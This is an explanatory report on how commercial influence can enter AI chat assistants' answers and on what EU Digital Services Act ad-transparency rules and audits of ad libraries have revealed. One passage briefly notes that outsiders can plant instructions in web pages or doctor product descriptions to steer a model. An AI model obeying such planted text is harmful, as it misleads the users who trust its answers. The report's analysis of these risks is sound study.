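# Auditing commercial influence in AI chat assistants: what platform ad transparency rules have shown

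## How advertising reaches chat assistants, and what the platform rules require

A chat assistant is a program that answers questions in text it composes on the spot. It uses a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of writing to continue text plausibly, then trained further to be useful in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT reaches more than 1.2 billion people a week, according to the company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude compete with it. People ask these assistants about homework, code and medical worries, and also about what to buy.

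That last use has drawn advertisers. Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for the advertising-industry body NAI, contrasts assistants with articles and search results. Those exist before the reader arrives, and the ad sits beside them as a separate layer. An assistant writes its reply for one person, in what feels like a private exchange. Commercial influence can therefore appear next to the answer, as before, or within it, where there is no obvious place for a label.

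Commercial steering is a change in an assistant's answers that serves a commercial interest, compared with what the assistant would have said without that interest. It is hard to detect because the user sees only one of the two answers. Social networks and search engines raised a milder version of this problem years ago, when users couldn't tell why they were shown a particular ad or why one post appeared first. The European Union responded with the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation that requires the largest services to publish their ads, explain their ranking, pay for audits and give researchers data. Experience with those duties is the closest existing test of how similar rules might work for assistants.

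### One shopping question, followed through

Suppose somebody asks a chat assistant, "Which quiet dishwasher under €600 fits a 45-centimetre gap?" Before the model receives the question, software places it in a longer text that usually opens with the operator instructions (engineers call them the system prompt). In this hidden text, a company tells the model how to behave. The company may be the maker of the assistant or a kitchen retailer that rents a model to run the chat window on its own site. These instructions can already introduce a commercial interest. One line telling the model to put the retailer's own brand first among comparable machines could bias every conversation about dishwashers, and customers would not normally see it.

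The software may then add memory, meaning notes the assistant has kept from earlier conversations. For example, the person may have a newborn and an open-plan kitchen, which is a good reason to rank the machines by noise but also information a seller would want. Snyder separates two easily confused uses of these notes. One is matching an ad to the current topic, which resembles ordinary contextual advertising. The other is building a lasting profile that follows the person from one conversation to the next. Memory could also bias the answer itself, for instance if the assistant based its recommendation on the highest price this person had accepted before.

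Prices and stock change faster than providers retrain their models, so the assistant uses retrieval, sending queries to a search index or product database and passing the results to the model. A product that the search does not return has little chance of appearing in the answer. The provider could rank paying merchants or its own shopping service higher. Manufacturers can also rewrite their web pages so that assistants retrieve and quote them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) cites research in which this practice made chosen sources more visible in models' replies. It also describes a proposed auction for the retrieval stage, in which the system retrieves an ad for each segment of the reply based on the bid and the ad's relevance.

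Commercial influence can also enter through tool calls, where the assistant hands part of the job to other software, such as a shop's stock checker, a delivery calculator or a checkout. In October 2026 Google opened a preview in which more than fifty outside apps plug into Search and Gemini. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google opens preview for third-party apps inside Search and Gemini* that the company left out the fees, the ranking of the apps and the data terms. The ranking matters because if two retailers both offer an app that can find a dishwasher, some rule has to settle which one the assistant calls. A great deal of money may depend on that rule, even if neither retailer has paid for it. Qiu and Mei make the general point that an early choice in a chain of such calls can sharply constrain everything that comes after it.

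The model then writes the answer one fragment, or token, at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities that depend on its training and the text so far. Training alone could therefore make the model favor one brand, leaving no instruction for an auditor to find. Researchers have also proposed selling influence at this stage. One design that Qiu and Mei review runs an auction over the tokens, blending the word probabilities that different advertisers would prefer. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system that used an open auction to put sponsored content into generated text.

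The last stage is display, when the person sees the answer, perhaps with a row of product cards and a buy button, and perhaps with an ad underneath. Somebody has decided the order of the cards and which shop the button leads to, and commercial interests can influence those decisions even when they haven't influenced the text of the answer.

### Where the interest comes from, and what form it takes

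Qiu and Mei distinguish three reasons a chat assistant might favour one dishwasher over others. The manufacturer may have paid the provider. The provider may favour its own products without any outside payment, which competition lawyers call self-preferencing. Or an outsider may have manipulated the material the model reads without the provider's cooperation, by doctoring a product description or planting an instruction in a web page. The answer could be word for word the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Qiu and Mei pair payment with disclosure, self-preferencing with antitrust enforcement, and outside manipulation with platform security.

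These forms of influence also leave different evidence. A payment leaves an invoice, while self-preferencing may leave a line in the operator instructions or a weight in the ranking code. A doctored web page may leave the provider with only a copy of the page, if it kept one.

Some arrangements fall under more than one of these origins. Snyder singles out affiliate and commerce deals, where the commercial relationship is harder to see than with an ordinary ad. A provider that takes a percentage of every dishwasher sold through its checkout earns more when a conversation ends in a purchase, and more still when the dishwasher is expensive, even though it hasn't sold anyone a placement.

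The same advertiser, such as a manufacturer, could pay for either a separate ad unit or woven-in promotion. A separate ad unit is a labelled advertisement beside or below the answer. Woven-in promotion is part of the answer itself and can affect its wording, which products it includes or the order in which it lists them.

Promotion woven into an answer need not name a product. Qiu and Mei, who define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities, sort it into four tiers. The most obvious is a product mention, where the answer names a particular dishwasher. In content framing, the answer might focus on water consumption, where one maker does well, and leave out repair costs. In behavioural redirection, it steers the person toward an action, such as opening a particular shop's checkout instead of reading an independent test. The deepest tier is long-term preference shaping,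 where months of conversations might lead someone to think a dishwasher should be replaced every four years. Only a product mention reliably gives a reader or an auditor's software a name to search for. Qiu and Mei do not treat all of this as harmful. A relevant product suggestion may well help a person who has too many options, but it is difficult to tell that kind of help from a conflict of interest.

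### What the companies run at the end of 2026

ChatGPT has the most developed advertising business among chat assistants. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, showing them only to logged-in adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and later that month it expanded to 31 more countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). On 31 August OpenAI announced that ad revenue had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By 21 October the ads had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Plus and Pro users see no ads, and Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

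The standard format is a card below the response, separate from it, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short text, a picture and a link. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, the system chooses an ad based on the context and intent of the current conversation, the ad's text and its landing page. If the user has personalisation switched on, it also considers signals from their other ChatGPT activity. Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords for which their product might be relevant. These hints guide the matching but do not guarantee a match.

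Eligible ads then compete in what OpenAI calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up. Say one dishwasher maker bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins, and it pays $2.50, because 2.50 times 0.8 equals the loser's 2.0. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's own weighting may be more complicated. The company does recommend starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click.)

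In October OpenAI described how it selects and serves ads in ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model coordinates the process and interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. Separate checks test each candidate for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, while filters apply targeting and policy rules and keep campaigns within budget. An auction tool, rather than the language model, sets placement and price, and a final check can suppress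 an ad that is inappropriate or late. A different model then writes a neutral introduction to the ad, so users do see generated text about an advertiser, but it comes from the advertising system and is separate from ChatGPT's answer.

OpenAI's central promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company repeated it in substance with the European launch and again in October. EconoTimes describes advertising services, models and code that run separately from the system that generates replies, so that a fault on the advertising side does not delay an answer, though the public description of this separation comes from OpenAI itself. The separation makes it plausible that ads do not influence an answer while it is being generated, but they could still influence answers over time. For example, a company could choose between two versions of its model partly by how much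 advertising their conversations attract, and the answers would gradually change even though no ad code was involved in generating them. This example is hypothetical, but a promise that ads do not influence answers has to cover it.

Advertisers are poorly placed to check because OpenAI gives them totals, such as views, clicks, spending and conversions, but withholds the conversations, which is right for privacy. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers also cannot see the queries OpenAI's system writes to match their ads, and that the company has no plans for prompt-level reports.

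Users are shown more information, though it varies between ads. In screenshots Snyder collected in May 2026, a Volkswagen ad below an answer about self-driving cars was marked as sponsored, with a line stating that ads do not influence answers and a link to four screens of explanation. A Hilton ad below an answer about Washington lacked the link, though a menu beside it let users hide the ad, report it or get an explanation of it. Several of OpenAI's advertising partners are members of Snyder's organisation. Snyder broadly approves of the format but still asks for a "verifiable separation" between what an assistant recommends and what someone has paid for it to show.

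Newer ad formats are more closely integrated with the conversation. In September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a labelled conversation with an agent that a business sponsors, ask it follow-up questions and go on to the business's website. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that this exchange is distinct from ChatGPT's "independent answers" and separate from the conversation the user began. The label applies to a whole generated conversation with a sponsored agent rather than to a card with a picture. In October, OpenAI announced a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT is making an image, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary, the ad is labelled and stays outside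 the image, and the first tests were for the United States only. OpenAI has also said that it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT, but has not specified what those would be.

Google first brought ads to its AI products through search. Qiu and Mei record that existing search, shopping and app campaigns can place ads above and below AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, and in some markets within them. Google sells these placements through its existing auctions, and advertisers cannot bid for them separately. It has since tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search. The Gemini app looks likely to follow. Horne (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to build ads for the app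 based on clues from several messages about what a person might buy. Google then made the job title less explicit but left the description unchanged.

Qiu and Mei describe the other companies' practices using official documents as of May 2026. Microsoft places ads below Copilot's response and chooses them based on the whole conversation in a session. A short "ad voice" explains how each ad relates to what the user was discussing. Meta had disclosed no paid placement inside Meta AI's replies, but it has a shopping mode and may use what people tell its AI to personalise posts and ads across its other services. The answer engine Perplexity sells products through its own interface but states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products.

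Anthropic has gone furthest in keeping ads out, committing to keep Claude free of sponsored links next to conversations, advertiser influence on responses, and third-party product placements that the user did not ask for. This promise is broader than OpenAI's because it also excludes separate ad units, but both concern the inside of a system that outsiders do not see. As worded, neither promise covers manufacturers who rewrite web pages to make a model more likely to mention their products.

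### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA places heavier duties on bigger services. The heaviest apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large".

Article 26 requires online platforms to let each user see, in real time, that an item is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, and who paid for it if that is someone else. Users must also be able to reach, from the ad itself, meaningful information about the main parameters that led the platform to show it to them and, where possible, about how to change those parameters. The article also bans ads that rely on profiling with sensitive data such as health, religion or sexual orientation.

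Articles 27 and 38 cover recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what a service shows each user. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must give the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change these parameters. Article 38 also requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person.

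Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditors check whether the service has met its duties under the DSA and any codes of conduct it has signed, and they give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not positive, they recommend measures, and the service has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. The law sets conditions on auditors' independence, but Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that services choose their own auditors.

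Article 39 requires every very large service that carries ads to keep a public ad library, which the law calls a repository. Both people and software must be able to search it, and each ad must stay in it while the ad runs and for one year after it last appears. Each entry gives the ad's content, the advertiser, the payer, the dates, the total number of people reached, and the main parameters used to target or exclude particular groups. The library must not contain personal data about the people who saw the ads.

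Article 40 governs data access. Regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance and require a service to explain how its algorithms work. Vetted researchers can apply through a national regulator for a service's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and study either systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or public health, or the measures a service takes against those risks. A lighter procedure gives qualifying researchers access to data already public on the service's interface.

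On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The additional duties take effect four months later, though how much of a generated answer they cover is a separate legal question.

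## Tests of the ad libraries

ChatGPT will have to keep a public ad library once its new duties take effect, around the turn of the year. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and other very large services have kept such libraries for about three years, long enough for outsiders to test them in several ways. The simplest test is to go through a library's search box and data fields with a checklist. A more laborious one is to collect ads from real users' screens and look for them in the library. Researchers can also buy an ad themselves, so they know what its entry should contain. Article 39 requires only "reasonable efforts" to keep the information accurate and complete.

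### Checklists

In 2024 Mozilla and the research company CheckFirst published *Full Disclosure*, a stress test of the ad libraries of eleven companies. According to *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026), they found missing data, limited access and tools that worked inconsistently, and concluded that no major platform had a library good enough for systematic auditing. Several of the libraries were only months old at the time and some have changed a good deal since, so the results mainly describe the libraries' early state.

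*Stress Testing Advertising Repositories*, published in May 2026 by the Austrian institute for applied telecommunications (ÖIAT), provides a more current checklist. ÖIAT turned Article 39 into 13 criteria covering access, search and the completeness of each entry. It rated Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat on each criterion as "yes", "partially yes", "partially no" or "no". All four companies met the basic formal requirements: they had a public page and an interface for software, and they left out personal data about the people who saw the ads. None complied fully, but Meta came closest and Snapchat was furthest away.

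The libraries differ most in how people can search them. A consumer group looking for advertisers of miracle slimming pills can type "slimming" into Meta's or TikTok's library and filter the results by country and date. Google's library accepts only an advertiser's name or a web address, and Snapchat's only an advertiser's exact username, so the group would already need to know who the advertisers were. Even with keyword search, obvious terms on TikTok often return nothing relevant, according to studies from 2024 and 2025 cited by ÖIAT, and searching Meta for a phrase copied from an ad does not reliably find that ad.

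To check whether the libraries were complete, ÖIAT's testers also noted ads in the platforms' feeds and then searched for them in the libraries. They could not find most of the ads they had seen on Snapchat. Meta's and Google's searches were more consistent, though some ads later disappeared from Meta's results, and ÖIAT cites Reuters reporting that Meta removed scam ads on purpose. The brief doesn't give the number of ads checked, so the share that testers could not find can't be calculated.

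The main results, as of April 2026, were these:

| | Meta | TikTok | Google | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by | any words, or advertiser | any words, or advertiser | advertiser or web address | exact username |
| Ad content | complete | video only, without description, hashtags or link | complete | link sometimes absent |
| Payer | self-declared, verification available | self-declared | self-declared, verification available | self-declared |
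| Targeting | age, gender, location | age, gender, country, occasionally interests and others | broad categories only | age, gender |
| People reached | exact figures | wide bands | wide bands, one country at a time | exact figures |
| Paid creator content | section nearly unusable | section nearly unusable | no section | section nearly unusable |

The payer row matters most for an audit of commercial influence. Each library has a field for who paid for an ad and another for who benefits from it, but advertisers fill in both themselves and can enter anything. Google and Meta offer to verify advertisers using company-register extracts or identity documents, but many advertisers run ads without being verified. TikTok and Snapchat can verify an account but have no check designed for advertisers. An entry may therefore look complete without naming anyone a regulator could find.

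The reach figures are a smaller but irritating problem. They are given in bands such as 1,000 to 10,000, so an ad that reached 1,100 people looks the same as one that reached 9,900. Google shows reach only for the selected country, so getting figures for the whole EU takes 27 separate queries.

Paid creator content, such as praise for a dishwasher in the middle of an ordinary video, is the closest thing on these platforms to woven-in promotion. The DSA requires platforms to let users declare such content, and very large platforms must put the declared items in their ad libraries. Meta, TikTok and Snapchat have sections for this, which ÖIAT found practically unusable. Creators do not label their paid work properly, so most of it never reaches the library. When an item does appear, visitors often cannot tell which product it promotes or who paid for it. YouTube creators can also label paid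 partnerships, but Google's library has no section for searching them.

These records depend on declarations by people who have a reason not to make them. Unlike a platform that hosts other people's videos, an assistant's provider runs the system that composes the text, so it could record its own paid insertions without waiting for anyone to declare them. But the provider itself would have a reason not to disclose them.

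Arcom, which supervises the DSA in France, published an analysis of the ad libraries on 17 July 2026. It called for measures to make them more effective, according to Satellifacts' *Arcom : appel à renforcer l’effectivité des registres publicitaires prévus par le DSA* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's regulatory tracker entry *France* (2026) lists search services, the legal category that now includes ChatGPT, among the businesses concerned, along with social platforms and online shops.

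The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (October 2026) addresses a related question: whether large platforms' measures against advertising harms work. It concludes that the DSA has so far failed to make this clearer. Even a perfect ad library would only partly resolve the question, because it lists the ads that ran but not those the platform stopped.

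Anyone with a browser can use a checklist to confirm that a field is absent or that a search returns nothing. The results may date quickly. Snapchat's library was barely usable in March 2026, but an update the next month improved it significantly. A more basic weakness is that a checklist can't show whether the information in a field is true or complete. ÖIAT rated Meta's targeting information as compliant because the library lists age, gender and location. Benzaamia and colleagues, who had the notices that Meta showed to users, counted 422 cases in which a notice also mentioned the user's interests or behaviour. Meta's library included none of these additional details.

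### Users' screens against the official record

Benzaamia and colleagues took their data from volunteers in Germany who had installed Who Targets Me, a browser extension for auditing online ads, especially political ones. When an ad appears, the extension records it, opens the "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice as though the user had clicked on it, and saves the notice's contents.

The researchers analysed 48,511 of these ad explanations. Of these, 38,011 came from Facebook and were collected between September 2017 and March 2025. The other 10,500 were random samples from Instagram, YouTube and X, with 500 a month from each platform between September 2024 and March 2025. For the comparison with the ad libraries, the researchers sampled 3,500 of the Facebook explanations from the same months, so the comparison started from 14,000 ads.

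Software sorted the explanations by looking for characteristic phrases. It distinguished seven kinds of targeting. Some are self-explanatory, such as age or location. Others need a word of explanation:

- Behavioural targeting uses a person's interests or past activity.
- Contextual targeting uses what the person is looking at or searching for.
- A custom audience is a list of existing customers that the advertiser uploads, usually as scrambled email addresses or phone numbers, so that the platform can find the same people among its users.
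- A lookalike audience consists of people who resemble such customers.
- Retargeting reaches people who have already visited the advertiser's website or interacted with its account.

The notices varied widely in quality. The share of explanation texts that were precise, with details such as an actual age range, was 99.6% on Instagram, 98.6% on Facebook and 76.8% on X. On YouTube, 98.9% were general, such as "Your activity". The platforms also differed in whether they told users who had made the targeting choices. Instagram's notice has separate panels for the advertiser's choices and for what Meta has inferred from the user's activity. On X, 88.6% of the texts mentioned the advertiser and none mentioned the platform's own algorithm. On YouTube, 84% mentioned nobody.

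The longer Facebook series shows that, around the time the DSA came into force, Meta began to separate the advertiser's criteria from its own inferences. This made responsibility clearer, but the explanations also became more abstract, with topics in place of specific attributes, and Meta stopped specifying where the data had come from.

The researchers tested the libraries by searching for each ad a volunteer had seen. At Meta, they could search by the ad's identification number if the extension had captured a valid one, as it had for 351 Facebook ads and 438 Instagram ads. They could not find 170 of the Facebook ads (48%) or 39 of the Instagram ads (9%). All of these ads had run within the previous year, so they should still have been in the library.

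The researchers could not determine the cause, but they suggest that the library may be incomplete or that Meta may remove entries early. However, Facebook and Instagram ads go into the same library, so a fivefold difference between them is hard to explain by the library alone. The extension collected its Facebook data differently, by intercepting the data behind the page, and a wrongly captured number would look like a missing entry. Facebook may also carry more of the kinds of ads that Meta later takes down. The 48% figure is a good reason to investigate, but treating it as the share of all Facebook ads missing from the library would be risky.

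Google gave the researchers no identifying number to look up, so they took the video identifier that appears in some ads' web addresses, copied advertisers' pages from Google's library, and searched the thumbnail images for the same identifier. This produced 806 possible matches from the 3,500 YouTube ads, but only 189 led to a single entry. For X, the researchers had to download a file for each advertiser by name and search it for the number of the promoted post. They found files for the advertisers behind 2,190 ads and matched 1,458 of those ads.

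For each matched ad, they checked whether the kinds of targeting named in the user's notice also appeared in the library entry. They did not count extra kinds in the entry as errors, since two people may see the same ad for different reasons. For each kind of targeting, the table gives the share missing from the library, followed by the number of notices that mentioned it.

| Targeting named in the user's notice | Meta | Google | X |
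|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 100% of 422 | 42% of 79 | 68% of 257 |
| Custom audience | 100% of 5 | 0% of 1 | 93% of 440 |
| Lookalike | 100% of 15 | 100% of 41 | 99% of 432 |
| Retargeting | 100% of 11 | – | 68% of 84 |
| Time of day | – | 100% of 131 | – |
| Age, gender and similar | 0% of 580 | – | 0.4% of 1,064 |
| Location | 0% of 565 | 0% of 189 | 0% of 1,427 |

Overall, Google's library omitted 46.5% of the targeting details shown to users, and X's omitted 28.9%. The same calculation gives about 28% for Meta. Nearly two thirds of Google's omissions are the time of day, for which its library has no field, and without that item its share falls to about 24%. All three libraries are reliable on the location an ad targeted, and the two that could be compared on age and gender are reliable there too. The other gaps are in the categories that depend on personal data and inference, which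 are the ones an auditor would most like to see.

X's figures have an added uncertainty because its library lists targeting terms without labels, so "computer games" could be an interest, a topic or a keyword. The researchers had to devise rules for sorting these terms, such as treating a hashtag as contextual targeting and an account name as a sign of a lookalike audience. Some interests counted as missing may therefore be in the entry but sorted into another category. That would still be a failure, though a different one, because a list that specialists cannot decode with confidence is of little use to anyone else.

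Even when X's user notice and library entry both listed an interest, the interests often differed. One user's notice might give an interest in "data centers" as the reason for an ad, while the library entry listed laptop and desktop computers. Benzaamia and colleagues suspect that X's own optimisation changes the criteria after the advertiser has set them, but they could not confirm this. Comparing two disclosures by the same company can reveal a contradiction, but not which disclosure is wrong, and it can't reveal a fact that both omit.

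The volunteers are also unlikely to be typical users, since they chose to install an extension that monitors political advertising, and a browser extension does not record what they see in a phone app. Random sampling from their data cannot correct for either problem. Still, no other method here starts from what real people saw, so no other could detect an ad the library never recorded.

A shared identifier would remove much of the labour. None of the three libraries gives an ad a stable number that a user could copy from the screen and search for. For YouTube, this left researchers with only 189 of 3,500 ads to compare. The fix looks easy, since platforms could print the same number in the ad explanation and the library entry. Chat ads would need it even more, because in ChatGPT a model writes an introduction to the ad. Two people may therefore see different words around the same card, and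 a search for either wording could fail even with full-text search.

### Test campaigns and test profiles

Benzaamia and colleagues avoided relying on the two unreliable records by becoming an advertiser. They created a YouTube campaign for users in France and targeted it only by location, which Google requires. They left age, gender, interests, keywords, devices and languages unrestricted, but switched on Google's optimisation, which lets the platform choose who sees the ad.

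The campaign's entry in Google's library listed three criteria as the advertiser's choices: geographical location, demographic information and contextual signals. The researchers had chosen only geographical location.

Google's optimisation may have used demographic and contextual information to place the ad, in which case the entry describes real targeting but is wrong about who chose it. Or the system may have used neither, and the entry describes targeting that never happened. The researchers could not tell which, because an advertiser can see its own settings but not the platform's decisions. The entry is wrong either way, and unlike in the comparison of notices and entries, the researchers knew the correct answer from the start.

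Although the result is certain, the test covered only one campaign on one platform, so it cannot show how often Google's library makes the same mistake. The test also required the platform to sell the researchers an ad. They tried to repeat the experiment on X, but after months of waiting, the company had still not verified them as advertisers when the study ended. A platform can therefore block this kind of audit without refusing it outright, by taking too long to verify the auditor.

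The researchers ran another controlled test from the user's side. They set up four new profiles with no viewing history. One was not logged in to Google, and one was logged in with ad personalisation switched off. The third had personalisation on but YouTube search history off, and the fourth had both on. The researchers used each profile to search for things that attract advertising, such as car hire, travel and online banking, and collected the ads and their explanations.

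The test used searches because they are easy to repeat exactly. Interest-based ads would not have worked, since a profile without interests might never receive the ad, leaving no explanation to compare. Across 60 searches, 11 ads reached all four profiles with the same advertiser, campaign and link. The profile with everything switched on consistently got "Search Terms" as one of the reasons, while the other three got only the time of day and the general location.

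Google probably showed the ad to all four profiles because of the search but disclosed this to only one. This is not proven, because the researchers had not bought these 11 campaigns and did not know their settings. A campaign aimed at everyone in the area could have reached some of the profiles by location alone. Combining the two experiments would settle the question. Researchers would buy an ad that targets only a search term, then search for that term from all four profiles.

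If the likely reading is correct, the people who had shared the least data also received the least complete explanation. The same could easily happen with ChatGPT, which matches ads to the conversation even when personalisation is off. An explanation that listed only personal signals would omit the main reason more cautious users saw the ad.

### The advertiser's choice and the platform's

Google's library mistakenly presents the platform's choice as the advertiser's, and the same mistake would do more damage in a record of chat ads. In older forms of online advertising, the advertiser picks an audience, such as women between 25 and 40 in Lyon, and the platform decides which of them see the ad. Benzaamia and colleagues note that this division was already shifting because advertisers increasingly leave the choice of audience to AI systems. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection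 regulator, describes organisations that use or are exploring AI even to set a campaign's goals.

Advertisers on ChatGPT can only hint at suitable conversations, and OpenAI's software does the matching out of their sight. For example, a dishwasher maker might supply the hint "small kitchens", and the system might then show its quietest and most expensive machine to a user who mentions a newborn who wakes at every noise. If the ad library listed "parents of young children" among the advertiser's choices, a regulator worried about companies exploiting exhausted parents would investigate the manufacturer first and overlook the software that made the connection. The manufacturer would have no documents to prove that it hadn't chosen that audience.

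The problem is worse when the commercial interest affects the answer itself. If a provider favours its own shopping service, there may be no outside advertiser. An entry with fields only for an advertiser's choices could then be complete and truthful but still not show that the provider steered the answer.

European law provides some support for separating what the advertiser selected from what the platform's optimisation added. Benzaamia and colleagues read the DSA as requiring libraries to show both. The clearest wording is in recital 95, which refers to both "targeting criteria" and "delivery criteria". However, a recital is part of an EU law's preamble, which guides the interpretation of the articles but does not create a duty by itself, and Article 39 refers more loosely to the main parameters used to reach particular groups. A service could therefore argue that one combined list is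 enough.

### The failures found

The tests point to five failures, and the evidence for some is much firmer than for others.

- Entries are incomplete. The evidence is strong for missing details, such as the interests absent from Meta's library, and weaker for missing ads. Nobody outside the companies has measured what share of all ads a library lacks, and a sound estimate would need either a representative panel of users or the service's own delivery logs.
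- Search is poor. This is the easiest failure to confirm, since anyone can try to find an ad by its subject in Google's or Snapchat's library. It persists at TikTok, which had made no visible progress by April 2026 on the improvements it promised the European Commission.
- Payers are unverified. ÖIAT wants identity checks to be compulsory for every advertiser on a very large service. Google and Meta already have the procedure and say they will gradually make it mandatory.
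- Attribution is wrong, or at best undivided. Benzaamia and colleagues demonstrated a false attribution in a single Google campaign. Meta, Google and X all present the targeting in their libraries as the advertiser's choice, but at Meta this may be accurate for the few criteria the library includes, because advertisers really do set age, gender and location there.
- Nothing links the ad a person saw to its record. Researchers have to reconstruct the connection from video thumbnails or downloaded files, and they lose most of their sample on the way. ÖIAT recommends regular independent completeness checks, in which somebody compares the ads that people actually saw with the entries in the library. With a shared identifier, such a check could cover thousands of ads at little cost.

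## Regulators' cases and researchers' requests for data

Outside testers can show that an ad library has gaps, but they can't make a company explain or close them. Under the DSA, the European Commission can demand internal documents, question a company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By December 2026 it had reached binding results in at least three cases involving ad transparency, against TikTok, X and the shopping site AliExpress.

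These cases are detailed, but they are a poor guide to which companies behave worst, because the Commission chooses whom to investigate. According to ÖIAT, the Commission had made no finding on the ad libraries of Meta, Google or Snapchat as of April 2026, even though Snapchat's came last in ÖIAT's checks.

### TikTok's promises

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. Its investigators analysed internal documents, tested TikTok's tools and interviewed experts (Lacourt, 2025, *European Commission preliminarily findings*). On 15 May 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's ad library broke the law because it gave too little information about what ads contained, whom they targeted and who paid for them, and because the public could not search it properly.

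TikTok responded to the Commission's preliminary finding by offering changes instead of contesting it. The Commission made the changes binding on 5 December 2025, so TikTok avoided a penalty for the time being, as Briegleb reported in *DSA Proceedings*. TikTok promised to show each ad in its ad library in full, as users see it in their feeds, including the web address behind its link, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. It also promised to update the library within 24 hours, disclose targeting criteria and demographic totals for the people reached, and add search options and filters. The deadlines ranged from two to twelve months, and the commitments bind the company for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026).

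When ÖIAT checked in April 2026, TikTok had implemented none of these commitments, though some were not yet due. If the deadlines ran from the date of the decision, the first passed in early February and the last would fall in early December 2026. ÖIAT's check appears to be the latest published one, so it is unclear whether TikTok has implemented any of the commitments since. Anyone can partly check this by opening a few entries to see whether they now include a link.

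The European Commission has also accepted binding promises from AliExpress. According to the Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*, they cover the transparency of its advertising and recommender systems and researchers' access to public data. They also address risks from the site's affiliate programme, in which outsiders earn a commission on the sales they bring in.

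### The fine against X

X contested the Commission's objections, and on 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million on three grounds. This was the first fine under the DSA. The Particle.news summary *EU Fines X €120 Million Under Digital Services Act Over Transparency Breaches* attributes €45 million to X's paid checkmarks, €40 million to its treatment of researchers and €35 million to its ad library.

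Of the three, the checkmarks come closest to commercial steering. When X was called Twitter, it gave a blue badge to accounts whose identity it had confirmed. X now sells the badge, and it also places paying subscribers' replies higher under other people's posts. The badge beside those replies suggested that X had checked who wrote them, and users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to find out what it now means (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). The Commission treated this as deceptive design.

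The public knows the details of the case largely because of a leak. The Commission keeps its evidence confidential and had not yet published its decision when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives posted a partly redacted copy on 28 January 2026. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the committee presented the decision as proof of European censorship. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) restates at length the objections of July 2024 and X's replies, then concludes that X broke the law.

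To search X's library, a user had to choose one country, one advertiser and a period. The results came only as a downloadable file, and even an empty file took three minutes and twenty seconds to arrive. The Commission's testers found that the user's browser sent a request every two seconds to check whether the file was ready, and that the tool released it only after exactly 100 requests. When the testers sent the 100 requests in quick succession, the same file arrived within seconds. At the normal speed, collecting one advertiser's ads from all 27 EU countries, one after another, would take an hour and a half. X confirmed that the wait resulted from the library's design, but denied slowing the tool on purpose and argued that near-instant results would require a costly rebuild.

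The library was also incomplete. A researcher at a Paris institute for complex systems took a random sample of 250 ads that 151 French users had seen on X between September 2023 and April 2024, and found only 58% of them in the library. The missing ads came largely from accounts that had since been suspended or deleted. X objected that the sample was very small, but the random error for 250 ads is only about six percentage points either way, too little to explain the missing 42%. X also made a better objection, that the study covered only France and the first months of the new rules.

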